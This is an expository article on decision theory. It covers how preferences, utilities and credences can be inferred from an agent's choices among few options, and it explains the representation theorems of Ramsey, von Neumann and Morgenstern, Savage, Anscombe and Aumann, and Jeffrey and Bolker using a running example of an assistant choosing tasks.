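# Eliciting preferences from choices among few options

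## What does it mean to read preferences from choices?

Eliciting preferences from choices means finding out what an agent wants by offering it options and recording what it picks. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. The main tools come from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics. Its central results are representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent can be described by numbers for how much it wants each outcome and, in many versions, how strongly it believes each relevant fact. Most of these theorems assume preferences over an enormous number of options, but an observer can usually offer only a few.

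Suppose an experimenter offers an assistant three tasks: A is proving a lemma (a minor mathematical result that helps to prove a larger one), B is writing a poem and C is sorting a list. The assistant may be a person or a program, and it carries out whichever task it picks. An option is something the assistant can choose, and a menu is the set of options offered together. An outcome is what the assistant ends up with, described in all the detail that matters to it. Options and outcomes are the same when the experimenter simply hands over the chosen task. They differ when the assistant can choose a bet, because the option is then the bet and the outcome is what the bet yields.

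### Samuelson's programme

The approach began in economics, as a reaction against explaining behaviour by feelings. The economists who founded modern consumer theory in the 1870s understood utility as pleasure and pain, which, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, nobody could observe directly. By the 1930s their successors used only rankings of better and worse, but these rankings were still in the consumer's mind. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). He wanted to define preference by choice and leave out mental states altogether.

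If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first over the second. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) trace how later economists built on this idea in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition from pairs to chains, so that if her choices reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C, they may not reveal a preference for C over A. Both Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an observer could know what the consumer would buy in every situation. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption and worked out exactly when some utility function fits a finite list of observed purchases.

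Economists kept Samuelson's method of studying preferences through choices, but few followed him in eliminating the mental notion of preference, and he may have changed his own mind later. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. Philosophers still dispute whether choices reveal preferences at all.

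### Choices, dispositions and preferences

Suppose that on Monday the experimenter offers A and B, and the assistant proves the lemma. That is a single choice from one menu, while a disposition to choose covers what the assistant would pick from any menu, including menus that nobody ever offers. Three tasks make seven menus. Three of those contain a single task and leave nothing to decide, so the assistant's disposition consists of what it would pick from A and B, from A and C, from B and C, and from all three. In general, n options make 2ⁿ − 1 menus, so six options already make 63.

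A preference relation lists every pair of options that an agent ranks, and whether it ranks the first above, below or level with the second. Menus are not part of the relation. But if the assistant ranks task A above B and B above C, and always takes the best task available, the ranking determines what it would choose from every menu. It would take A whenever A is available, and B when only B and C are.

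Elicitation has to infer preferences from choices, and that inference can fail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a polite dinner guest called Erna takes nothing when the fruit basket holds only one apple, but would take the apple if the basket also held an orange. No single ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. An observer can make the choices fit one ranking by describing the outcomes more finely, so that taking the last piece of fruit differs from taking one of two. But then Erna's two choices no longer concern the same pair of outcomes, and the observer learns less from each.

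Theorists usually require a preference relation to have two properties. The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent when both hold. When neither holds, the two options are incomparable, a case that completeness rules out.

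Transitivity lets an observer ask fewer questions. If she has seen that the assistant strictly prefers A to B and B to C, she can conclude without asking that it strictly prefers A to C. The usual argument that rational agents have transitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers the first of three stamps to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps, she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. Critics question the argument's assumption that every improvement is worth some money to her, whatever she has traded before.

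There is also a well-known argument that indifference is not transitive. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each cup has one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. An observer who chains together many small comparisons may therefore wrongly infer indifference between the two ends, and can avoid this error by asking about them directly.

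### Ties and incomparable options

The assistant's choice on Monday fits a strict preference for A over B, but it fits a tie equally well, since the assistant may have picked arbitrarily between two tasks it likes the same. Even when an agent is indifferent, an observer only ever sees it take one option. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, calls this problem indifferent selection. If the assistant always takes a strictly preferred task when there is one, the observer can conclude only that it does not strictly prefer B to A.

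Mistaking indifference for preference can do harm. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines three neighbours voting on whether to plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground. It then wins two votes to one, leaving Anna worse off and nobody better off. If the neighbours may name both projects, the trees win.

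Gerasimou also ran a laboratory experiment in which 138 people chose among pairs of gift cards and could select more than one pair from each of 50 menus. For 100 of them, some ranking perfectly fits the choices that remain after deleting at most 15 of the 50. That allowance is generous, but none of 10,000 simulated random choosers met it, and the most consistent of them needed 25 deletions. Among those 100 people, 83% had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking, and the average was more than three. Every pair of cards was worth £20, so the design probably made ties more common than they would be among, say, jobs or houses. An observer who allowed only one selection per menu would still have missed all of these ties.

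Incomparability differs from a tie, although an observer may be unable to tell them apart. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. If she ranked the two losses equally, any slight improvement to one option would decide the choice, but saving a single stone of the pyramids hardly does that. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a similar test for ties, which adds a very small sum of money to one option and checks whether the person then chooses it. Danan later generalised this test. Reflection can resolve some cases of incomparability, while others could be resolved in several ways or may never be resolved.

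If we assume that an agent's preferences are complete, its choices from pairs reveal them directly, apart from the problem of ties, as Danan (2005) notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. Without that assumption, the inference is harder. A forced choice can hide incompleteness because the agent must pick one of the listed options and cannot abstain or declare a tie. The record therefore looks complete whether or not the agent has a complete ranking. If we define preference as choice, completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out.

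### Order and distance

A utility is a number that stands for how much an agent wants an outcome. For any finite set of options, a complete and transitive ranking is enough to assign utilities, with higher numbers for preferred options. But the ranking doesn't determine how far apart the numbers are. Suppose the assistant chooses A over B and B over C, and the observer takes both choices as strict preferences. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. On the first assignment, writing a poem (B) is almost as good as proving a lemma (A), while on the second it is barely better than sorting a list (C).

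Measuring distances between options requires an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, on which ratios of differences have meaning but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If B lies three quarters of the way from C up to A, utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for C, B and A express that. So do 1, 4 and 5, which are the first set multiplied by four, plus one. Even an interval scale does not allow an observer to call one task twice as desirable as another, or to compare two assistants. Both could have identical numbers even if one found sorting a torment and the other found it merely dull.

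The standard way to measure distances uses lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with stated probabilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. The experimenter offers a lottery between A and C and adjusts the chance of A until the assistant is indifferent between the lottery and getting B for certain. If u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0, and the assistant is indifferent when the chance of A is 3/4, then u(B) = 3/4.

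The method assumes that the assistant values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These averages are useless if the utilities only show the order of the outcomes. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery is better. If only the order matters, we can describe the same assistant equally well by changing the 5 to a 10, since the four outcomes keep their ranking. But the second average is then 5, which makes the second lottery better.

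### Belief and desire in a single choice

Outside the laboratory, options seldom come with stated probabilities, so the agent has to rely on its own credences, which are degrees of belief represented as probabilities between 0 and 1. An act is an option described by the outcome it yields in each possible state of the world. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, gives Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence in the states that lead to that outcome.

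Suppose an experimenter offers the assistant a choice between writing a poem (task B) and a bet that gives it task A if it rains tomorrow and task C otherwise. Let u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.5 and u(C) = 0, and suppose the assistant assigns rain a probability of 0.7. The bet has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is higher than the poem's 0.5, so an assistant that maximises expected utility takes the bet.

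The experimenter has to work backwards. She sees the assistant take the bet and turn down B, and she knows neither the credence nor the utility of B. She may set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary anyway. Writing p for the credence in E, the expected utility of the bet is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. So, setting ties aside, the choice establishes one thing:

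p > u(B)

A credence of 0.9 with u(B) = 0.8 satisfies this. That assistant is confident of rain and likes writing poems nearly as much as proving lemmas. A credence of 0.3 with u(B) = 0.2 also satisfies it, but that assistant doubts that it will rain and likes writing poems only slightly more than sorting lists. If every possible pair of credence and utility is a point in a square, the choice rules out half of the square. Asking the same question again rules out nothing more, but an experimenter who already knew from another source that the credence was 0.3 could conclude that u(B) is below 0.3.

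Choices that do not look like bets also depend on both beliefs and desires. An assistant that declines to prove a lemma may dislike proofs, or it may believe the lemma is false and the attempt would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of choosing a university education, which depends on what a person expects it to lead to and how much she values those results. Ramsey, and later Savage, proved theorems that separate belief from desire, but they require the agent's preferences over many further bets.

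### Four ways for a set of options to be small

There may be few outcomes to choose among. Three tasks, for example, allow only six strict rankings, or thirteen counting ties, and there is no option between A and B that an experimenter could use to measure preferences more finely.

An experiment may distinguish only a few states. If the experimenter offers bets only on rain, there are two states, rain and no rain. With three tasks as prizes, there are nine possible acts, including three that give the same task whether or not it rains. Adding a second event, such as whether a train arrives late, raises the number of states to four and the number of acts to 81. Until the experimenter adds that event, the assistant's choices among her bets can't provide evidence about its credence that the train will be late.

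The experimenter may use few menus, asking few questions about the options she has. Afriat's finite list of purchases covered few menus, although each purchase ruled out a great many affordable alternatives. Gerasimou's experiment had only six outcomes but used nearly every possible menu, with every pair, triple and set of four. This coverage is why it could recover rankings with ties.

Finally, there may be no way to combine outcomes into gambles. The experimenter might be able to assign tasks but not to make the assignment credibly depend on a coin toss or the weather. A thousand tasks would then give a long ranking, but any claim about how far apart the tasks are in preference would need a further assumption. With lotteries at every probability, three tasks are enough to place B between A and C to any precision, provided that the assistant maximises expected utility. The assistant's bet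 on rain involves a gamble but is small in the other three ways, with three outcomes, two states and one menu.

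## How does a representation theorem turn choices into beliefs and desires?

The bet on rain gave the experimenter one inequality, p > u(B), with two unknowns. In *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, Ramsey worked out which further bets would let her measure each unknown separately. She starts with a proposition whose credence she can find without knowing any utilities, uses that credence to measure utilities, and then uses the utilities to measure every other credence.

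Ramsey assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, at least roughly and when it chooses deliberately. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) defends him against the charge of assuming what he needed to show, because Ramsey was trying to measure beliefs rather than justify a theory of rational action. Ramsey compared the assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is false.

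### A proposition believed to degree one half

The experimenter first looks for a proposition N that the assistant does not care about in itself and thinks is exactly as likely to be true as false. "This coin will land heads" is the obvious candidate, but she doesn't have to assume that the assistant thinks the coin is fair. She offers it two bets with the same two tasks, A and C, as prizes. The first bet, (A if N, C if not), gives A if N is true and C if it is false. The second, (C if N, A if not), swaps the prizes.

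Suppose the assistant strictly prefers A to C but is indifferent between the two bets. If n is its credence in N, then

n × u(A) + (1 − n) × u(C) = n × u(C) + (1 − n) × u(A)

which rearranges to (2n − 1) × (u(A) − u(C)) = 0. The utilities of A and C differ, so 2n − 1 must be zero and n is one half. An assistant that thought heads more likely would have preferred the bet that puts A on heads.

Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if the agent does not care whether it is true. Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars, which makes no difference to anything he cares about. Neutrality matters because a proposition that is not neutral can change the value of the prize. Suppose N is instead the proposition that a seminar on the lemma will go ahead. A proof is worth 1.5 to the assistant if the seminar takes place and 1 if it does not, while a sorted list is worth 0 either way. The two bets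 then have expected utilities of 1.5n and 1 − n, which are equal when n is 0.4. An experimenter who overlooked the seminar's effect on the proof's value would infer a credence of 0.5 from the assistant's indifference between the bets.

It is doubtful that any proposition is perfectly neutral. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) objects that Ramsey's definition depends on logical atomism, the disputed theory that the world consists of independent elementary facts. He adds that other common definitions give little reason to expect neutral propositions to exist, and he proves several theorems in Ramsey's style that do not use the notion of neutrality. Bradley concedes that N matters to anyone who holds a bet on it, but thinks the method needs only propositions that leave the agent's attitudes to other propositions unchanged.

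### From half-belief to utility

Bets on N allow the experimenter to compare differences in utility. Let a, b, c and d be any four outcomes, and suppose that the assistant is indifferent between (a if N, d if not) and (b if N, c if not). Each prize has a probability of one half, so

½u(a) + ½u(d) = ½u(b) + ½u(c)

and therefore u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d). In other words, a exceeds b by as much as c exceeds d. Getting a instead of b when N is true exactly makes up for getting d instead of c when N is false. If the assistant preferred the bet on a and d, the difference between a and b would be the larger one.

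The experimenter can now build a scale, again setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Suppose the assistant finds task B exactly as good as (A if N, C if not). Getting B for certain is the same as getting B whether or not N is true, so A exceeds B by as much as B exceeds C, and u(B) = 0.5. She then adds a fourth task D, translating a letter, and finds that the assistant likes it as much as (A if N, B if not). D is therefore halfway between A and B, so u(D) = 0.75.

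Each further halving requires another task at the midpoint of an interval, and after k rounds the marks on the scale are 1/2ᵏ apart. To extend the scale beyond A, the experimenter can look for a task F such that A is as good as (F if N, C if not). A is then halfway between F and C, so F has a utility of 2.

The experimenter can also use these numbers to predict choices not yet seen. The bet (D if N, C if not) has an expected utility of 0.375, so the assistant should choose B over it. If it takes the bet, either a measurement was wrong or the assistant does not maximise expected utility.

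### From utility to other credences

Suppose the assistant finds x for certain exactly as good as (y if p, z if not), where p can now be any proposition. Writing P(p) for its credence in p, we have u(x) = P(p) × u(y) + (1 − P(p)) × u(z). Solving for the credence gives

P(p) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z))

Let E be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose that D is as good as (A if E, C if not). Then P(E) = (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75. Even if we knew that u(B) = 0.5, the assistant's earlier choice of the rain bet over B would show only that its credence in E was above 0.5.

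The calculated probability must not depend on the prizes. If the experimenter replaces C with B in the bet on rain, the bet's expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The assistant should therefore be indifferent between this bet and a task halfway between A and D, and the formula again gives (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Ramsey assumed that such ratios always agree, but Fishburn notes in *Subjective Expected Utility* that Ramsey did not say how to express this as an axiom about preferences. E doesn't have to be ethically neutral, but the prizes must be described fully enough that rain does not change their value.

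More complicated bets reveal conditional credences. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between a bet that gives B if it rains and C if not, and a bet that gives A if it rains and the afternoon train is late, and C otherwise. Both bets give C if it doesn't rain, so given rain, B is as good as a bet that gives A if the train is late and C if not. Since B's value is halfway between A's and C's, the assistant's credence that the train will be late if it rains is 0.5. Its credence in both rain and a late train is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Ramsey used conditional credences like this to show that the assigned numbers satisfy the laws of probability.

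### From a procedure to a theorem

The procedure could still produce contradictory results, because a different half-believed proposition, perhaps about a die instead of a coin, might put D somewhere else on the scale. Ramsey's axioms rule this out by requiring all neutral, half-believed propositions to rank bets in the same way. The axioms also make utility differences behave like differences between numbers. For example, if a exceeds b by at least as much as c exceeds d, and b exceeds e by at least as much as d exceeds f, then a exceeds e by at least as much as c exceeds f. An Archimedean axiom excludes infinitely large differences, and richness axioms guarantee that an outcome always exists at the required midpoint.

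Bradley shows that the proof then relies on Otto Hölder's theory of measurement. If an ordering of differences meets these conditions, some utility function u reproduces it, and any other function that does so has the form a × u + b, where a is greater than 0. Credences are still unique, because each is a ratio of utility differences. Adding b to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, and multiplying by a changes the top and bottom of the ratio equally.

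Ramsey left out much of the proof, which he thought would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". He was also relaxed about how to run the procedure, and imagined an experimenter who persuaded her subject that she had the power of the Almighty and could offer any possible course of the world. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, objected that persuading someone of this would change the beliefs the experimenter was trying to measure. Elliott reports Bradley's suggestion of asking the subject to choose as if the options were available, though the subject then only says what it would choose.

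### Other theorems, other options

Later theorists changed what the agent chooses among. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries, Savage used acts, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann used acts that pay lotteries. Jeffrey used propositions, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) supplied the theorem for Jeffrey's theory.

| Theorem | Objects of choice | Numbers recovered | Uniqueness |
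|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey (1926) | Outcomes and bets on propositions | Utilities first, then credences | Credences unique; utilities unique apart from zero and unit |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) | Lotteries with stated probabilities | Utilities only | Utilities unique apart from zero and unit |
| Savage (1954) | Acts assigning an outcome to each state | Credences first, then utilities | Credences unique; utilities unique apart from zero and unit |
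| Anscombe and Aumann (1963) | Acts assigning a lottery to each state | Utilities and credences | Credences unique; utilities unique apart from zero and unit |
| Jeffrey and Bolker (1965–67) | Propositions | Utilities and credences together | In general, a family of pairs related by fractional linear transformations |

### Stated probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need a half-believed proposition, because their lotteries come with probabilities attached. Besides completeness and transitivity, they assumed two axioms:

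- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if X ≽ Y, then a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z is at least as good as one that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z.

In the example with four tasks, the proof starts from continuity, which guarantees that B and D are each as good as some lottery between A and C. Suppose B is as good as a 50% chance of A and otherwise C, and D is as good as a 75% chance of A and otherwise C. By independence, a lottery that gives B or D with equal probability stays equally good when we replace B and D with their matching lotteries, which leaves a 62.5% chance of A and otherwise C. We can reduce any other lottery over the tasks to a single chance of A in the same way, and the assistant prefers the lottery with the higher chance of A. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, that chance is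 the lottery's expected utility.

Some people reject continuity because they would not accept any risk of death for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a very small risk of being killed by a car.

Independence faces a stronger challenge from an example by the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version with 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people take the $2,500. This switch violates independence, because the change affected both options equally. No utilities fit both choices, because preferring the certain $2,400 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed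 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), while preferring the $2,500 in the second choice requires the opposite. If an experimenter measured such a person's utilities, the results could depend on which lotteries the experimenter used.

This theorem also doesn't measure beliefs. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, complained that it uses numerical probabilities but gives no way to observe them in behaviour. An experimenter might announce a 75% chance of A that the assistant treats as 60%. If the assistant is indifferent between that lottery and a task, the task's utility is 0.6, but the experimenter will record 0.75.

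### Acts and states

Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. In his theory, the agent has beliefs about states, wants outcomes and ranks acts. Savage defined comparative belief by means of bets with the same prizes. If the assistant prefers A to C, it thinks rain more likely than a late train when it prefers (A if rain, C if not) to (A if late, C if not). Each of his main axioms helps to turn such comparisons into numbers:

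- Ordering: preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle: where two acts give the same outcome, it does not matter which outcome that is. If (A if rain, C if not) is better than (B if rain, C if not), then (A if rain, B if not) is better than B in all weathers. This makes it possible to speak of the assistant's preferences given rain. Allais's pattern of choices violates the principle, just as it violates independence.
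- State neutrality: the agent ranks outcomes in the same way whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that it is certain will not occur. Otherwise a preference for betting on rain might only mean that proofs are more attractive on wet days.
- Independence of the prize: if the assistant would rather stake A than C on rain than on a late train, it must make the same choice between events when B replaces A. Its judgement of which event is more likely then doesn't depend on what it can win.
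- Non-triviality: the agent is not indifferent among all acts, since such an agent would reveal no beliefs.
- Divisibility: the agent can split the states into events of arbitrarily small probability. This richness axiom turns an order of likelihood into numerical credences.

Repeated coin tosses show how divisibility works. Suppose the assistant considers all four results of two tosses equally likely. If it thinks rain is as likely as at least one head, its credence in rain is 0.75. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, so comparing an event with sets of these results can narrow the assistant's credence in it to an interval of width 1/1,024. Once Savage had derived credences, he could use events in place of stated probabilities and apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to find utilities. Fishburn points out that this reverses Ramsey's order.

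Savage needed one more axiom for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Roughly, under this axiom, if one act is better than every outcome a second act could yield, the second act cannot be better than the first. Fishburn later proved that the axiom implies that utilities have an upper and a lower limit, which Savage had not realised when he wrote his book.

Savage's credences are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.75 in rain. We could instead describe it as having a credence of 0.5, and multiply the utility of every task by 1.5 if it rains and by 0.5 if it does not. An act that gives x if it rains and y otherwise then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.5u(x) + 0.5 × 0.5u(y), which is 0.75u(x) + 0.25u(y), the same as under the first description. Both descriptions therefore predict the same choices among all acts.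 Savage's theorem excludes the second by considering only utility functions that do not vary with the state. State neutrality does not exclude it, because the assistant still ranks the tasks in the same order whether or not it rains.

### Horse races and roulette wheels

Anscombe and Aumann gave a shorter derivation using acts they called horse lotteries. A horse race with no stated odds determines which lottery the agent receives, and a random device with known chances, such as a roulette wheel, then determines the prize. In the running example, rain replaces the race. The experimenter offers the assistant a choice between (A if rain, C if not) and a spin of the wheel that gives A with a stated probability and otherwise C. If the assistant is indifferent when that probability is 0.75, its credence in rain is 0.75.

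The theorem assumes that preferences over these options satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It also assumes that improving the lottery in one state, while leaving the others unchanged, never makes an act worse, and that the agent is indifferent between spinning the wheel before and after the race. Credences are then unique even with only two states, because the wheel provides the fine gradations of probability that Savage had to get from the states.

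The wheel's probabilities are assumed rather than derived from preferences, which critics of the approach consider a weakness. Fishburn addresses this by counting the wheel's positions as states too, so the experimenter can check whether the assistant treats equal sectors of the wheel as equally likely.

### Propositions as options

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent both believes and desires propositions. We can read a preference for p over q as a preference for learning that p is true. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, then the utility of p, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is

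U(p) = U(p₁) × P(p₁ given p) + U(p₂) × P(p₂ given p) + …

This formula allows an act to influence what happens. A smoker can consider how quitting changes her life expectancy, whereas Savage would require her to describe states that her decision cannot affect. Jeffrey also did not need strange acts, such as one that gives someone a miserable, wet stroll in dry weather.

Bolker's theorem requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous over a set of propositions that the agent can always divide further. It also needs two less familiar axioms. Averaging requires that if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" lies between them in preference, or level with them if they are equally good. Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it", makes it possible to compare credences. Suppose p and q are equally good and r is better than either, and no two of them can be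 true together. If p is less likely than q, then "p or r" is better news than "q or r", because r is more likely given the first than given the second. If the agent is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", then p and q are equally likely, and the axiom requires the same indifference for every other suitable r.

Fishburn finds averaging puzzling when the propositions are acts. Suppose the assistant can freely choose between writing a poem and sorting a list, and prefers the poem. It might regard "I will write a poem or sort a list" as just as good as "I will write a poem", since it will choose the poem anyway. But Bolker's axiom requires it to rank "I will write a poem" strictly higher, which makes sense only if the assistant thinks it might sort the list.

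### Why credences are not unique in Jeffrey's theory

Suppose someone else will assign the assistant exactly one of the tasks A, B and C tomorrow, and the experimenter asks which news about the assignment it would prefer to hear. The table gives two sets of numbers for this assistant. Zero on the utility scale is now the utility of learning nothing new.

| News | First credence | First utility | Second credence | Second utility |
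|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A or B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.7 | −0.86 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −6 |

Both utility columns give the same ranking, including the tie between "B" and "A or C". But under the first set of numbers the assistant thinks C is more likely than A, and under the second it thinks A is six times as likely as C. We cannot tell from its preferences about the news which set is right.

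The second set follows from the first by a general rule. Let M(p) = P(p) × U(p), the utility of a proposition multiplied by its credence. When two propositions cannot both be true, we can find M for "one or the other" by adding their separate values of M, just as we add credences. If we mix M and P in fixed proportions, the results therefore also add up correctly:

M′ = aM + bP

P′ = cM + dP

Dividing M′ by P′ gives the new utility:

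U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. It preserves the ranking as long as ad is greater than bc and the denominator stays positive. The values of c and d must also make the new credences sum to 1 over all the possibilities. The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. For A, the new credence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the new utility is 2 / (0.5 × 2 + 1) = 1. When c is positive, as here, the transformation raises the credence of better propositions relative to worse ones, and the change in utilities exactly offsets this.

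If c = 0, the new credences are the same as the old ones and only the zero and unit of utility change. When utilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, because any other value would give some very good or very bad proposition a negative new credence. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives unique credences in this case, whereas Savage's full set of axioms forces utilities to be bounded.

Savage avoids the problem because his agent can compare bets that move the same prize from one event to another. Suppose the assistant can bet on either A or C being tomorrow's task, to win a small prize that it values equally whatever task it gets. It would bet on C if it had the first set of credences in the table, and on A if it had the second. But these bets specify what happens *if* a proposition is true, and Jeffrey's original theory contains no such conditional options. Richard Bradley showed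 in 1998 that adding conditional propositions, with suitable further axioms, restores unique credences and an ordinary interval scale of utility.

The philosopher James Joyce prefers to add conditions on the agent's comparative beliefs, which also make the credences unique. He does not regard Jeffrey's result as a defect, because he sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preferences alone should determine everything an agent believes. Economists who accept only preferences as evidence of belief cannot add conditions on comparative beliefs, and this may help explain why most of them have ignored Jeffrey's theory.

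## Why do these theorems need so many options?

The axioms of a representation theorem are either consistency axioms, which restrict how an agent may rank its options, or richness axioms, which require that there be enough options to rank. Richness is why Ramsey's experimenter needed a task exactly halfway in value between any two others, and why Savage's needed events of ever smaller probability. An assistant can choose sensibly even when no such tasks or events exist.

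We can sort the axioms by whether every agent that maximises expected utility must satisfy them. Every such agent must satisfy transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, apply this test to Savage's axioms for acts with finitely many outcomes, and only divisibility, which Savage numbered P6, fails it. An assistant that distinguishes only two states, rain and no rain, can maximise expected utility without error and still violate P6.

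An experimenter can refute transitivity with three choices, and she would learn something about the assistant by doing so. From a violation of P6, she would learn only that the assistant has too few events to bet on. No finite record of choices could establish that P6 holds, because it requires that events can be divided without end.

### What the richness axioms do in the proofs

Savage counts every function from states to outcomes as an act. With five states and three outcomes, there are 3⁵ = 243 acts and 243 × 242 / 2 = 29,403 pairs of acts. At one question a minute, asking about every pair would take 20 days without a break. An experimenter who assumes transitivity can sort the acts with about 1,600 well-chosen questions, but she loses most of her chances to test that assumption.

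Savage needs all these functions because his proof repeatedly takes acts apart and recombines them. For example, to apply the sure-thing principle, the experimenter must be able to change what two acts give in dry weather and leave the rest of each act unchanged. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, call this operation cut-and-paste and observe that Savage assumed it without listing it as an axiom.

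Some of the functions are constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage's agent ranks only acts, so Savage uses constant acts to rank outcomes. Task A is better than task C if "A whatever the weather" is better than "C whatever the weather". State neutrality and the independence of the prize both rely on this ranking. So does the definition of comparative belief, since we can't learn the agent's beliefs from a bet on rain unless one of its prizes is better than the other.

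P6 concerns the states. Suppose the agent prefers act f to act g, and take any outcome, however good or bad. P6 requires that the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so small that replacing the result of f or g with that outcome on any one event leaves the preference unchanged.

No finite set of states satisfies this. Suppose the only states are the six faces of a die, which the assistant considers equally likely. It prefers f, which gives A on a six and C otherwise, to g, which always gives C. However the experimenter divides the faces into events, each event contains at least one face. Changing g to give A on any one of these events therefore makes A at least as likely under g as under f, so the assistant no longer prefers f. The same argument works for any finite set of states if f gives A on the least likely state that the agent doesn't rule out.

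P6 lets Savage measure belief. He divides an event into two parts and a leftover, such that adding the leftover to either part makes it at least as likely as the other. Each further round enlarges the two parts and at least halves the leftover, so by the tenth division the leftover has a probability of at most 1/512. It may never vanish, so Savage removes it by joining infinitely many pieces into a single event. He can then divide any event into two equally likely parts, then four, and so on. But to join the pieces, he has to assume that any infinite sequence of events can be combined into another event. Together with P6, this assumption requires at least as many states as there are real numbers. Savage thought it peculiar to insist on the assumption, but he saw no other way to complete the proof.

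Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs many options because the probabilities in its lotteries must be fine enough to satisfy the continuity axiom. Suppose that u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.75 and u(C) = 0, and that the experimenter's wheel has ten equal sectors. She can offer 66 different lotteries over the three tasks, but she can give A only a 70% or an 80% chance, so none of her lotteries between A and C matches B. Continuity fails even though the assistant maximises expected utility. A wheel with 100 equal sectors allows 5,151 lotteries, including one between A and C that matches B, but no lottery between A and C would match a task with a utility of 0.755. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the agent ranks lotteries at every probability. Decision theorists call this type of requirement solvability, because it guarantees that some option solves an equation such as p × u(A) + (1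 − p) × u(C) = u(B), and Ramsey's midpoints serve the same purpose.

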